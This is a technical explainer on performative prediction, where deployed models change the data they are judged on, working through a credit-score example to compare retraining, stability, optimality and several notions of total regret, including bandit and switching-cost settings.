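# Total regret when each deployed model changes the data

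## Models that change the data they are judged on

Performative prediction is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies predictive models whose use changes the population they predict. A navigation app that forecasts a quick trip along one road sends drivers onto that road, which slows the trip and makes the forecast wrong. A bank that rates an applicant as likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In both cases, data collected while one model is in use don't show how well a different model would do, so the deployer has to use the other model on real people to find out. Total regret adds up how much worse the models deployed along the way did than the single model that would have done best, taking into account that model's own effect on the data.

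This worry is much older than machine learning. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts could not work, because people would act on them and so make them wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain it using a square with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast, and at that point the published forecast comes true. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, defined a machine learning version of the problem, and nearly all later work uses their definitions.

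### The definitions

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that fix its predictions, and z for one data point, such as a borrower's records and whether the borrower repaid. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on z. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that z always comes from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with a **distribution map**, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data once model θ is in use. The deployer does not know this map. They also assume that the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever models came before it. This is a simplification, since real populations take time to react.

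The **performative risk** of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameter θ affects both the loss and the data, which causes most of the subject's difficulty. The **decoupled performative risk**, DPR(θ, θ′), separates these two effects. It is the expected loss of model θ′ on the data that result from deploying θ, so PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). The deployed model comes first here, but some papers, including *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026), put it second. For the navigation app, the decoupled risk measures how well a new forecasting model would have fitted the traffic that the old one caused. The company can estimate this from its records, but it can learn the new model's performative risk only by deploying that model.

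Two kinds of model can then be considered good. The **performative optimum** has the lowest performative risk. A **performatively stable** model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model back. The two coincide when there is no feedback, but generally differ otherwise. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that stability is easier to check than optimality. A deployer can check stability by collecting data under the current model, refitting, and seeing whether the model changes. Checking optimality would require knowing how every other model performs on the data that model would produce.

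One more quantity measures the strength of the feedback. A distribution map has **sensitivity** ε if

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models.

W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 or "earth mover's" distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand, W₁ is the least work, measured as the amount of sand times the distance it moves, needed to turn one heap into the other. If ε is zero, the model has no influence on the data. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) observe in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* that ε for a traffic app grows roughly with the number of drivers who use it.

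### The score example

A small case makes all of this computable by hand. Suppose an agency publishes a single score θ between 0 and 1 for a group of borrowers. Lenders offer better terms when the score is higher, and better terms make repayment easier. Let z = 1 mean that a borrower repays and z = 0 that the borrower defaults, with

P(z = 1) = 0.3 + 0.25θ.

A score of 0 leads to 30% repayment and a score of 1 to 55%. Changing θ changes the probability of repayment by a quarter as much, so the sensitivity ε is 0.25.

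The agency's loss is ½(θ − z)² + ½(1 − z). The first term is ordinary squared error. The second charges half a point for every default, whatever the score was. Because z is either 0 or 1, z² equals z, and the whole expression collapses to ½ + ½θ² − zθ. Taking the average over data produced by θ, for some other score θ′, gives

DPR(θ, θ′) = ½ + ½θ′² − (0.3 + 0.25θ)θ′,

and setting θ′ = θ gives

PR(θ) = 0.5 − 0.3θ + 0.25θ² = 0.41 + 0.25(θ − 0.6)².

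The performative optimum is therefore 0.6, with a risk of 0.41, and any other score has an excess risk of 0.25(θ − 0.6)².

When the data stay fixed, the score θ′ that fits them best is their repayment rate, 0.3 + 0.25θ. A score is stable when it equals the repayment rate it causes, so θ = 0.3 + 0.25θ, which gives θ = 0.4 and a risk of 0.42.

The stable score is accurate, because 40% of borrowers repay when the agency announces 0.4. When it announces the optimal score, 0.6, only 45% repay. On the data that the stable score produces, 0.6 has a loss of 0.44, compared with 0.42 for the stable score. But deploying 0.6 raises repayment by five percentage points, which lowers its loss to 0.41. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reach a low risk: *learning*, which means fitting the data at hand, and *steering*, which means moving the population to where the loss is lower. Switching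 from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 0.02 to the loss through learning and removes 0.03 through steering. An agency that started at 0.6 could not tell from its own data that this score was optimal. On those data, 0.45 would have a lower apparent loss of 0.399, but after the agency switched to it, the loss would be 0.416.

The optimal score depends on which loss the agency chooses. If the loss omits the charge for defaults and keeps only the squared error, the optimum falls to 0.35, below the stable score, because the agency now does better when default is more common and so easier to predict. The stable score stays at 0.4 because the charge does not depend on θ and so does not affect refitting.

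### Retraining from zero

Most organisations cope with shifting data by retraining: they fit a new model to the latest data, deploy it, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised version, with unlimited data in each round, repeated risk minimization. In the score example each new score is the repayment rate under the last one. An agency that starts at 0 goes through these rounds:

| Round | Score deployed | Repayment rate | Performative risk | Excess risk | Total regret so far |
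|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.0900 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.433 | 0.0225 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.394 | 0.423 | 0.0127 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.394 | 0.398 | 0.421 | 0.0106 | 0.136 |
| 5 | 0.398 | 0.400 | 0.420 | 0.0102 | 0.146 |

The distance to 0.4 shrinks to a quarter of its size every round. This is the simplest instance of a model that *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses. In that model, the average outcome is a fixed signal (here 0.3) plus a feedback coefficient (here 0.25) times the prediction, and each step multiplies the error by the coefficient.

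The last two columns behave quite differently from the distance to 0.4. The excess risk falls quickly from 0.09 to about 0.01 and then stops falling. Jagadeesan and colleagues define **performative regret**, the total regret in question (there are rivals, with other baselines), as the sum over deployments of the excess risk:

Reg(T) = Σ (E[PR(θₜ)] − PR(θ_PO)), for t from 1 to T.

The retraining agency's total regret after T rounds is very nearly 0.01T + 0.096. The early errors add 0.096 in total, while the settled error adds 0.01 every round, so after a thousand rounds the total is about 10.1 and almost all of it comes from the settled error. Theorists want regret to be *sublinear*, meaning that the average per round goes to zero as T grows. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that methods that converge to stable points do not generally achieve this, because stable points are generally not optimal.

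The retraining agency had the information to do better. Hardt shows that in models of this kind, two consecutive updates reveal the feedback coefficient. Here the first update is 0.3 and the second is 0.075, a ratio of 0.25. An agency that knew the response was linear could calculate the optimum from this ratio, but plain retraining does not use it.

### When retraining converges at all

The score example is an easy case. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model whenever ε < γ/β and the loss satisfies two conditions. It must be γ-strongly convex in θ, meaning that it curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ, and its slope in θ must change by at most β per unit change in the data or in θ.

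Two models a distance r apart produce data at most εr apart, so the slopes of the resulting losses differ by at most βεr. Because the losses have curvature at least γ, that difference can move the minimum by at most βεr/γ. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same model from every starting point. In the score example, γ and β are both 1 and the factor is 0.25, as in the table.

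All of the conditions are needed. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the loss is convex but has no curvature. The loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and y equal to εθ, and retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the feedback. In another of their examples, the loss is squared error and the outcome switches abruptly from 1 to 0 when the score reaches one half. No stable score exists, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 and has a loss of 1 every round, the highest possible. The optimal score, one half, has a loss of one quarter.

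Cutoffs like this are common in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold get extra help, and the graduation rate jumps at the threshold. Such a map has infinite sensitivity. Strong feedback causes trouble even when it is smooth. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a problem for which nobody expects a fast algorithm. Its hard cases use the same loss as the score example, up to a constant, but with many parameters instead of one.

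A deployer who wants stability can choose at random from a mixture of models. Farina and Perdomo show that a stable mixture always exists and is easy to find for any distribution map, as long as the loss is convex. (In the cutoff case, a coin toss between one half and a score just under it is stable.) *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) then reduces the number of deployments needed, so that it grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. Hardt's remedy for strong positive feedback is to penalize large predictions, which makes retraining converge however strong the feedback is but also moves the resting point. In the score example, a penalty weight of 0.25 would move it to 0.3, further from 0.6 than before. All of these results are about reaching a resting point, but low regret depends on where that point is.

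### How far a stable model can be from the best one

Perdomo and colleagues showed that if the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum. In the score example, the bound is 0.5 and the true distance is 0.2. So when feedback is weak and the loss is well behaved, retraining leads to a model near an optimum.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that retraining can converge to the worst available model even when feedback is moderate. Take a single data point z = εθ and the loss −βθz + (γ/2)θ². The performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ², and the stable model is θ = 0. Under the theorem, retraining converges to this model for every ε below γ/β. But if ε is above γ/(2β), the coefficient of θ² is negative, so θ = 0 has the highest risk of any model. When ε is between these two thresholds, retraining therefore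 converges to the worst model, and the gap in risk between it and the best available model grows without limit as the deployer allows larger values of θ.

*Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) gives a coin-flip example. A feature X is +1 or −1 with equal chance, the model predicts a success probability of 0.5 + θX, and the true probability becomes 0.5 + εθX. The performative risk under squared error is 0.25 + (1 − 2ε)θ². If ε is 0.9 and θ is 0.5, the model predicts certain success when X is +1 and certain failure when X is −1. People react to these predictions, the true probabilities become 0.95 and 0.05, and the risk is 0.05. Because the predictions are slightly too extreme for the resulting data, retraining lowers θ to 0.45. This weakens the link between X and the outcome, so the next retraining lowers θ again. Repeated retraining moves θ toward 0, where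 the model correctly predicts 50% for everyone but the risk is 0.25.

The same calculation shows why performative risk can be non-convex even when the loss is convex. On a convex curve every local minimum is a global minimum, so a deployer who keeps reducing the risk will reach the lowest value. In the score example, the loss contributes ½θ², which bends the curve upward, and the feedback contributes −0.25θ², because the score multiplies an outcome that depends on the score. The sum is 0.25θ², so the curve still bends upward. If the feedback coefficient rises from 0.25 to 0.6, PR(θ) becomes 0.5 − 0.3θ − 0.1θ², which bends downward throughout. Retraining still converges, to 0.75 with a risk of 0.219, but the best score is now 1, with a risk of 0.1. The regret per round is about twelve times as large as before.

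Performative risk can fail to be convex even when DPR is convex in each argument separately. The product −xy is linear in x and linear in y, but along the diagonal x = y it is −x², which is concave, and performative risk is DPR with its two arguments equal. Miller and colleagues showed that a condition called mixture dominance is enough to guarantee convexity when feedback is weak. It requires that the data produced by a blend of two models never have a higher expected loss than the same blend of the two models' data. Under this condition, which the score example satisfies, the performative risk is convex for every ε up to γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining. For some distribution maps, the risk stays convex at any strength of feedback. Outside such cases there is no general guarantee of convexity, and some recent methods have weaker goals than minimizing the risk globally. *Trust-Region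 Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026), for example, presents a method designed only to find a point where the risk is locally flat.

Stable and optimal models can also differ when the performative risk is convex. In another example from Miller and colleagues, the data have a fixed mean μ and a standard deviation of εθ, and the loss is half the squared error. For every ε, the performative risk is convex and the stable model is μ. The optimum is μ/(1 + ε²), because a smaller θ makes the data less noisy.

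Their experiments on synthetic data are consistent with this. In a linear regression whose outcomes shift with the model, two retraining-style methods came close to the optimum at ε = 0.01. At ε = 100 they made no progress, while methods that search for the optimum directly kept improving.

### Deploying models as a bandit problem

A deployer who wants to find the optimum has to try models that do not look best on the current data. The standard framework for this is the *bandit problem*, named after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown average payouts, and each pull of an arm gives one noisy payout from that machine alone. Pulling an unfamiliar arm to learn about it is *exploring*, and pulling the arm that has paid best so far is *exploiting*. A gambler who only exploits may keep playing a mediocre machine forever, while one who only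 explores never uses what they learn. Regret is how much less the gambler wins than someone who pulled the best arm from the start.

In performative prediction each model is an arm, and deploying it is a pull. The score example has an arm for every number between 0 and 1, and retraining gets stuck at 0.4. Exploring from there can add more regret in the short run, since a round at a score of 1 has an excess risk of 0.04 instead of 0.01. But suppose the agency spent twenty rounds at the worst possible excess of 0.09 and that this somehow sufficed to locate 0.6. Its total regret would stop at 1.8, which the retraining agency passes in round 171. This example makes exploration look easier than it is, because real deployments return noisy results and a real model may have thousands of parameters, with far too many arms to try one by one. However, a deployment reveals more than a payout, because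 the deployer sees the borrowers themselves and can compute how any other score would have done on them.

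## What total regret counts

Under the definition above, each round adds one term to the total, whether the model scored a hundred borrowers or a million. This causes no problem in the setting that Jagadeesan and colleagues study, because every round brings in the same number of people, m₀. In their example, a deployer can update the model at the start of each week and counts regret at the end. A model that stays in place for five weeks therefore counts as five deployments.

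Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback*, let the number of people vary. If the deployer shows model θ_τ to n_τ people, and N is the number of people over all deployments, their regret is

R_N = Σ_τ Σᵢ ℓ(z_τ,ᵢ; θ_τ) − N·PR(θ_PO), for i from 1 to n_τ.

Their reason is that searching for the best model exposes people to worse ones along the way. They think the total should cover everyone exposed to those models, and that the quality of the final model alone is too narrow a test.

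Both totals use the same benchmark, the risk of the performative optimum. Jagadeesan and colleagues add up expected losses, so no deployment can lower their total, while Chen, Tang and colleagues add up the losses that actually occurred, so theirs also depends on chance. An agency that publishes the optimal score of 0.6 has a loss of 0.08 on each borrower who repays and 0.68 on each who defaults. Over 10,000 borrowers, its realised regret is zero on average but typically about 30 above or below. Publishing 0.4 to the same people would raise expected regret to 100. With only 100 borrowers, the typical swing is 3 and the expected regret from publishing 0.4 is 1, so chance would hide the mistake. Because these swings grow with the square root of N, a high-probability bound on realised regret can't in general grow more slowly than that. When the performative risk is convex, Chen, Tang and colleagues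 prove a bound that grows at this rate.

The other difference is the weight of each deployment, and it can reverse a ranking. Suppose that two agencies each make ten deployments and reach 100,000 borrowers in all:

| Agency | What it deploys | Regret over deployments | Expected regret over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Score 0 in nine pilots of 100 borrowers each, then 0.6 for the other 99,100 | 0.81 | 81 |
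| B | Score 0.4 ten times, for 10,000 borrowers each time | 0.10 | 1,000 |

Agency A looks eight times worse if each deployment counts equally, but twelve times better if each person counts equally. Counting people seems more sensible here for most purposes, because Agency A's bad scores reached fewer than 1% of borrowers.

The comparison assumes that 100 borrowers respond to a score just as 10,000 would. Both definitions make this assumption, because D(θ) doesn't depend on how many people see the model. The assumption is false for a traffic app. A forecast shown to only 100 drivers doesn't change traffic, so a small pilot would reveal almost nothing about the effects of a full launch.

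Regret can be linear in the number of deployments but sublinear in the number of people. Suppose an agency tests a score of 0 on one borrower in every odd round, and in every even round publishes a score of 0.6 to a group that grows by one each time. Its regret over deployments is 0.045T, which is linear. Its expected regret over people is also 0.045T, but the number of people, N, grows roughly as T²/8, so the average regret per person goes to zero. Chen, Tang and colleagues state that their algorithm has sublinear regret by either count, though for deployments they treat the number of people behind each estimate as a constant. Neither total shows which people bore the losses, and both keep the benchmark fixed even if the population drifts.

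### Regret on the observed data

Online learning, the study of algorithms that make a decision each round as data arrive, mostly uses a different benchmark. **External regret** compares the deployer's losses with those of the best fixed model on the data that actually came in:

Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ).

External regret scores the rival model on the data that the deployed models produced, rather than on the data the rival would have caused. An agency that publishes the stable score, 0.4, every round has no external regret, but its performative regret is 0.01 per round. (With one real borrower per round, the best score in hindsight is the share of borrowers who happened to repay, and total external regret is 0.12 on average, regardless of the number of rounds.) An agency that publishes 0.6 every round has no performative regret, but its external regret is about 0.011 per round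 because 0.45 would have fitted its data better.

This conflict isn't special to constant scores. If an agency's scores have mean m and variance v over the rounds, its average regret per round, on expected losses, works out as

external: 0.25v + 0.281(m − 0.4)²

performative: 0.25v + 0.25(m − 0.6)².

External regret per round goes to zero only if the scores settle at 0.4, and performative regret per round goes to zero only if they settle at 0.6, so no sequence of scores can bring both to zero.

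Farina and Perdomo use low external regret to obtain the stable mixtures mentioned in the previous section. They start with any deterministic online algorithm whose external regret after T rounds is at most R_T, whatever the losses are. They deploy the models it picks, θ₁ to θ_T, and draw one data point from the distribution that each produces. They then consider the mixture that picks one of these T models uniformly at random, and prove that, in expectation, no fixed model does better than this mixture by more than R_T/T on the data the mixture produces. If R_T is sublinear, the mixture therefore becomes stable as T grows. The theorem holds for any distribution map, provided the loss is bounded.

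The proof is short. Fix a rival model and ask how much better it does than θₜ on D(θₜ), on average over the rounds. This expected advantage splits into two parts:

- the rival's advantage on the data points that were actually drawn, which sums to at most R_T because the algorithm has low external regret
- the gap between the expected advantage and the actual one, which averages to zero because the algorithm fixes θₜ before the population produces zₜ

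The terms in the second part are martingale differences, meaning that each has mean zero given everything before it. The argument works because online algorithms have guarantees that hold against an opponent who sees the model before choosing the loss. A population that reacts to the model counts as such an opponent, even though it usually isn't malicious.

Known bounds for online algorithms then apply directly. If the loss is γ-strongly convex with slopes no larger than G, an agency that refits to all the data collected so far keeps R_T/T to at most (G²/2γ)(ln T + 1)/T. In the score example, G and γ are both 1, so after 1,000 rounds no fixed score could beat the agency's mixture by more than about 0.004. Its performative regret over those rounds would still be about 10.

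Refitting to all past data can work where retraining on only the latest round does not. In the cutoff example from the previous section, retraining on the latest round alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If the agency instead starts at 1 and refits to all the data it has seen, every second score after that is exactly 1/2, and the others are 0, 1/3, 2/5, 3/7 and so on. The losses approach 1/4, the lowest possible, and total regret grows only logarithmically. Farina and Perdomo give the cutoff example as a case where a stable mixture is also optimal.

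A stable model need not be optimal, and can even be the worst one available. Farina and Perdomo leave open which conditions would make stability and optimality coincide. In the score example, the formula for external regret shows that the only stable mixture always picks 0.4, so their theorem leads to the same score as retraining. This approach also depends on convex losses. Farina and Perdomo's paper on using few deployments gives an example with the non-convex loss 1 − (z − θ)², where for every mixture some fixed model does better by at least a quarter.

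The theorem extends to several deployers who shape the same data, such as competing navigation apps. If each has low external regret on its own losses, none of them could have gained much by using a different fixed model on the data they produced together. Earlier results for this case needed a condition that became harder to meet as the number of deployers grew.

### When low regret of one kind rules out the other

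Researchers knew about the conflict in the score example before performative prediction had a name. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) studies a spam filter facing senders who can alter their emails slightly to get through. This is a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to an action and followers respond to it. **Stackelberg regret** compares the leader's losses with those of the best fixed action, given the responses that action would have provoked. Jagadeesan and colleagues describe performative regret as the analogue of Stackelberg regret.

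Chen, Liu and Podimata proved that there are cases where every sequence of filters with sublinear external regret has linear Stackelberg regret, and the other way round. Their example has two filters, h and h′, with these error rates:

| Filter judged | On emails sent under h | On emails sent under h′ |
|---|---|---|
| h | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| h′ | 0.05 | 0.25 |

On either set of emails h′ makes fewer errors, so anyone who judges by the observed data will settle on it. But each filter is used only on the emails senders write in response to it, and on those h does better, with 0.20 against 0.25. The figure of 0.90 comes mostly from the three quarters of senders whose emails are legitimate but fall just short of passing h. They adjust their emails to get through when h is in use, but h′ lets them through unchanged, and h would wrongly block those unchanged emails.

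If the leader uses h in a share q of the rounds, the average external regret per round is 0.15q and the average Stackelberg regret is 0.05(1 − q). Lowering one raises the other, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where the move that is better against any given behaviour by the other player leads to the worse outcome.

In some games, one regret does bound the other. If the followers' response to an action is always the worst one for that action, Stackelberg regret is at most external regret, so low external regret guarantees low Stackelberg regret. If their response is always the best one for that action, external regret is at most Stackelberg regret, so low Stackelberg regret guarantees low external regret. The paper proves both inequalities correctly, but its one-line summaries swap the implications. The score example fits neither case, because a score of 0.6 does better on its own data than on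 the data from 0.4, but would do better still on the data from a score of 1.

### Opponents that remember

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) found a related flaw in the usual definition of regret. The adversary is whatever sets the losses, and an adaptive one can react to the player's past actions. Ordinary regret compares the player's losses with those of a fixed action y in each round, calculated as if the adversary had still reacted to the actions the player really took. No player could be in that position, because the adversary could react to y once the player used it.

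Bad play can also have low regret under this definition. Suppose the adversary answers one action by giving every action the maximum loss of 1 in the next round. If a player keeps repeating that action, regret stops growing because every alternative has the same loss. Arora and colleagues proposed **policy regret**, which compares the player's losses with those the player would have had by playing y from the start, with the adversary reacting to y.

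Ordinary regret and policy regret agree when the loss depends only on the current action, as it does in basic performative prediction. If the loss of round t is PR(θₜ), both equal performative regret, so a deployer can use standard bandit algorithms. The external regret in Farina and Perdomo's theorem is different because it holds the data point zₜ fixed and changes only the model that predicts it.

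The connection is clearer if borrowers react one round late, so that the loss in round t is DPR(θₜ₋₁, θₜ). Ordinary regret then compares the agency's loss with DPR(θₜ₋₁, y), the loss of a rival score y on data from the agency's own previous score, while policy regret compares it with PR(y). An agency that always publishes 0.4 has no ordinary regret but 0.01 of policy regret per round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines the converse question of whether low policy regret implies low external regret. In this example it does not, because an agency that always publishes 0.6 has no policy regret but about 0.011 of ordinary regret per round.

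No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary whose losses depend only on the player's first action. If that action was the wrong one, the player gets a loss of 1 in every later round. The player's ordinary regret is zero because nothing it does after round one changes the losses, but a different first action would have avoided them all.

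If the adversary remembers only the last m rounds, the player can repeat each action for a block of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m, and treat the average loss over the block as a single observation. Actions from earlier blocks affect only the first m losses in each block. For a bandit with finitely many arms, blocking turns an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows as √T into one whose policy regret grows as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The same idea matters for populations that take time to respond.

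### From total regret to a final model

At some point most deployers want to stop exploring and keep one model. Low total regret means that the models they deployed were good on average, so they can pick one of the T past models uniformly at random. Its expected excess risk is Reg(T)/T, because the expectation over the draw is the average over the rounds. This doesn't require convexity, and the only assumption about the distribution map is that a model produces the same data distribution whenever it is in use.

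The random draw has to weight deployments the same way the total regret does. If the total counts people, the deployer should pick a person at random and keep the model that person got. For Agency A above, drawing a deployment at random gives an expected excess risk of 0.081, because nine of the ten deployments were bad pilots. Drawing a borrower at random gives about 0.0008.

Excess risk is never negative, so the chance that a randomly drawn model's excess risk is more than twice the average is at most one half. If ten models are drawn independently, the chance that all of them are that bad is below one in a thousand. The deployer can choose among the ten using the loss records it already has, as long as each model was in use long enough to give a reliable estimate.

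Averaging the parameters of the past models is another option, and it is at least as good when the performative risk is convex. An agency that alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 has an excess risk of 0.01 in every round, and the average of its scores is the optimum, 0.6. Without convexity, the average can be much worse than the past models. In the coin-flip example from the previous section, with ε = 0.9 and θ between −½ and ½, the performative risk is 0.25 − 0.8θ². Both ½ and −½ are optimal, with a risk of 0.05. A deployer who alternates between them has no regret, but the average of the two models is 0, which has the highest risk in the range, 0.25.

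Averaging the deployed models may not find a near-optimal model in the main setting that Chen, Tang and colleagues study, because the performative risk there is convex in the parameters of the data distribution that θ produces but not in θ itself. They claim that it will, citing the standard result that sublinear regret gives a near-optimal point of a convex function. The deployer could instead average the distribution parameters and look for a model that produces that average, or draw a past model at random.

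A bound on total regret guarantees little about the last model, since an algorithm that explores occasionally may be exploring when it stops. Jagadeesan and colleagues separately prove a guarantee for the last model of their main algorithm, which gradually rules out bad models. With zooming dimension d (roughly, a measure of how many clearly different near-optimal models there are), the last model's expected excess risk after T deployments shrinks as T^(−1/(d+2)), up to logarithmic factors. This is the same rate as the leading term of their bound on average regret. If d is 1, making the excess risk ten times smaller takes about a thousand times as many deployments.

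Low total regret yields a good final model at no loss in the rate, but the conversion in the other direction is weaker. An agency that spends half its rounds at score 0 and then switches to 0.6 ends with a perfect model and a total regret of 0.045T. A good search method yields low total regret only if the deployer also limits how long the search lasts, for example by searching for n rounds and keeping the resulting model for the rest. If the search leaves a gap of about 1/√n and each search round adds at most a constant to the regret, the total is of order n + T/√n. This is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), and the regret then also grows as T^(2/3).

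### The cost of switching models

None of these totals includes the cost of deploying a new model, which is the main constraint for many organisations. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a large social media platform that might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. An agency that moves from 0.4 to 0.6 saves 0.01 per round, so it needs 100 rounds to recover a deployment cost of 1.

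Arora and colleagues point out that their framework can represent a switching cost as an adversary that remembers one round and adds loss when the action changes. Repeating the same action throughout each block also limits the number of switches. With 1,000 rounds in blocks of ten, the player switches at most 99 times. The main algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues likewise keeps each model in place for many rounds to get a precise estimate. It therefore releases far fewer than T different models, although its regret does not reflect this reduction.

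Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2020) distinguished two schedules for deploying a model trained by gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that lower the loss on the latest data. With *greedy* deployment, the deployer releases the model after every step. With *lazy* deployment, the deployer takes many steps on data from the current release before making the next one. In the score example, if data are unlimited and each step moves the score a tenth of the way towards the current repayment rate, greedy deployment needs 60 releases to reduce the score's distance from 0.4 to a hundredth of its starting value. Lazy deployment needs four if it runs each fit to the end. Real data are noisy, though, and the lazy deployer needs enough of them per release to make a full refit worthwhile. Farina and Perdomo's proof for gradient descent covers the greedy schedule, and they leave open whether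 lazy versions of online algorithms also lead to stable mixtures.

Their later paper reduces the number of deployments more directly. In the score example, its method repeatedly halves the range of possible scores. The agency publishes 0.5 and sees 42.5% of borrowers repay. The score is higher than the repayment rate, so the agency discards everything above 0.5 and tries 0.25 next. Seven releases narrow the range to less than 0.01. With d parameters, the algorithm uses the average slope of the loss at the deployed model to choose which part of the remaining space to cut away. Once that space is small enough, it computes, from the records alone, how to weight the deployed models so that their mixture is stable.

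This method needs on the order of d·log(1/δ) deployments, up to logarithmic factors, to get within δ of stability. Earlier methods needed a number that grows as a power of 1/δ. Farina and Perdomo also prove that when δ is below 1/d, no algorithm can use substantially fewer deployments in the worst case. The method needs more data per deployment, however, on the order of 1/δ² people, or 1/δ if the loss is strongly convex. It returns a mixture of models, but when feedback is weak enough for εβ/γ to be at most 1, the weighted average of those models is also stable, so the deployer can use that single model instead.

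The improvement applies only to the search for stability. The agency that reaches an answer in seven releases by halving still arrives at 0.4, not 0.6.

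## Learning only from each model's measured loss

The simplest way to search for the performative optimum is to treat each model as an arm of a bandit and to keep one number from each deployment, its average loss. With m₀ people in round t, Jagadeesan and colleagues write this estimate as

P̂R(θₜ) = (1/m₀) Σ ℓ(zₜ,ᵢ; θₜ), for i from 1 to m₀.

The estimate of each model's loss is correct on average, and because losses are assumed to lie between 0 and 1, its errors are mild enough for standard bandit algorithms. A deployer who learns only from this estimate has *bandit feedback*. This approach wastes the rest of the data, but it needs no theory of how people react to a model.

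Noise is a problem even with a single parameter. In the score example, the expected loss is only 0.01 lower under a score of 0.6 than under 0.4, while one borrower's loss has a standard deviation of about 0.3 under 0.6 and 0.2 under 0.4. The agency needs about 5,000 borrowers under each score before a difference of 0.01 is twice its standard error. There are also infinitely many scores, so the agency needs some reason to think it can infer something about nearby scores from one it has tried.

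### How fast the risk can change

The usual condition is that the risk is *Lipschitz*: it changes by at most some constant L per unit change in the model. Jagadeesan and colleagues derive this from separate conditions on the loss and on the population. Suppose the loss changes by at most L_θ per unit change in the model's parameters and by at most L_z per unit change in the data point. For any two models θ and θ′, add and subtract the loss of θ′ on the data from θ:

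PR(θ) − PR(θ′) = [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(θ, θ′)] + [DPR(θ, θ′) − DPR(θ′, θ′)].

The first bracket compares two models on the same data, so its size is at most L_θ‖θ − θ′‖. The second compares one model on two data distributions. Think of them again as heaps of sand. Moving some sand a certain distance changes the expected loss by at most L_z times the amount times the distance, and the cheapest way to turn one heap into the other takes at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ of work. The second bracket is therefore at most εL_z‖θ − θ′‖, and together

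|PR(θ) − PR(θ′)| ≤ (L_θ + εL_z)‖θ − θ′‖.

In the score example, L_θ and L_z are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so L = 1.25, but the true risk curve is never steeper than 0.3. The bound is loose because it adds the largest possible size of each effect, even though the two effects have opposite signs at high scores.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the cutoff example, where the outcome drops from 1 to 0 once the score reaches one half, ε is infinite and the bound is useless. But the risk is (1 − θ)² below one half and θ² above it. Both pieces equal one quarter at θ = 1/2, and the curve is never steeper than 2, so a bandit algorithm given L = 2 could easily find the optimum.

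### A fixed grid

Given L, the deployer can choose a finite grid of models and ignore the rest. If there are d parameters, each between 0 and 1, a grid with spacing s contains about s⁻ᵈ models, and one of them lies within s of the optimum, up to a factor that depends on d. Using only models on the grid therefore adds at most about Ls to the regret per round.

The deployer also has to find the best model on the grid. It takes about (log T)/Δ² trials to establish that a model is worse than the best by Δ. Each trial costs Δ, so that model adds about (log T)/Δ to the regret. Models with a tiny Δ take very long to rule out but cost little per trial. Balancing these cases gives the standard result for K arms, a regret of order √(KT log T). The total is then of order

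LsT + √(s⁻ᵈ T log T).

A finer grid lowers the first term and raises the second. They are equal when s = (log T / L²T)^(1/(d+2)), which gives a regret of order

T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · L^(d/(d+2)) · (log T)^(1/(d+2)).

With one parameter, regret grows roughly as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds with one borrower each, the agency would need a grid of about 50 scores, and the bound would guarantee an average regret of no more than roughly 0.05. That is five times the 0.01 the agency would lose by retraining and staying at 0.4. The agency would probably do much better than the guarantee, because its risk curve is almost flat near 0.6. A grid score that misses the optimum by 0.01 adds 0.000025 of regret per round, whereas the Lipschitz bound allows for 0.0125.

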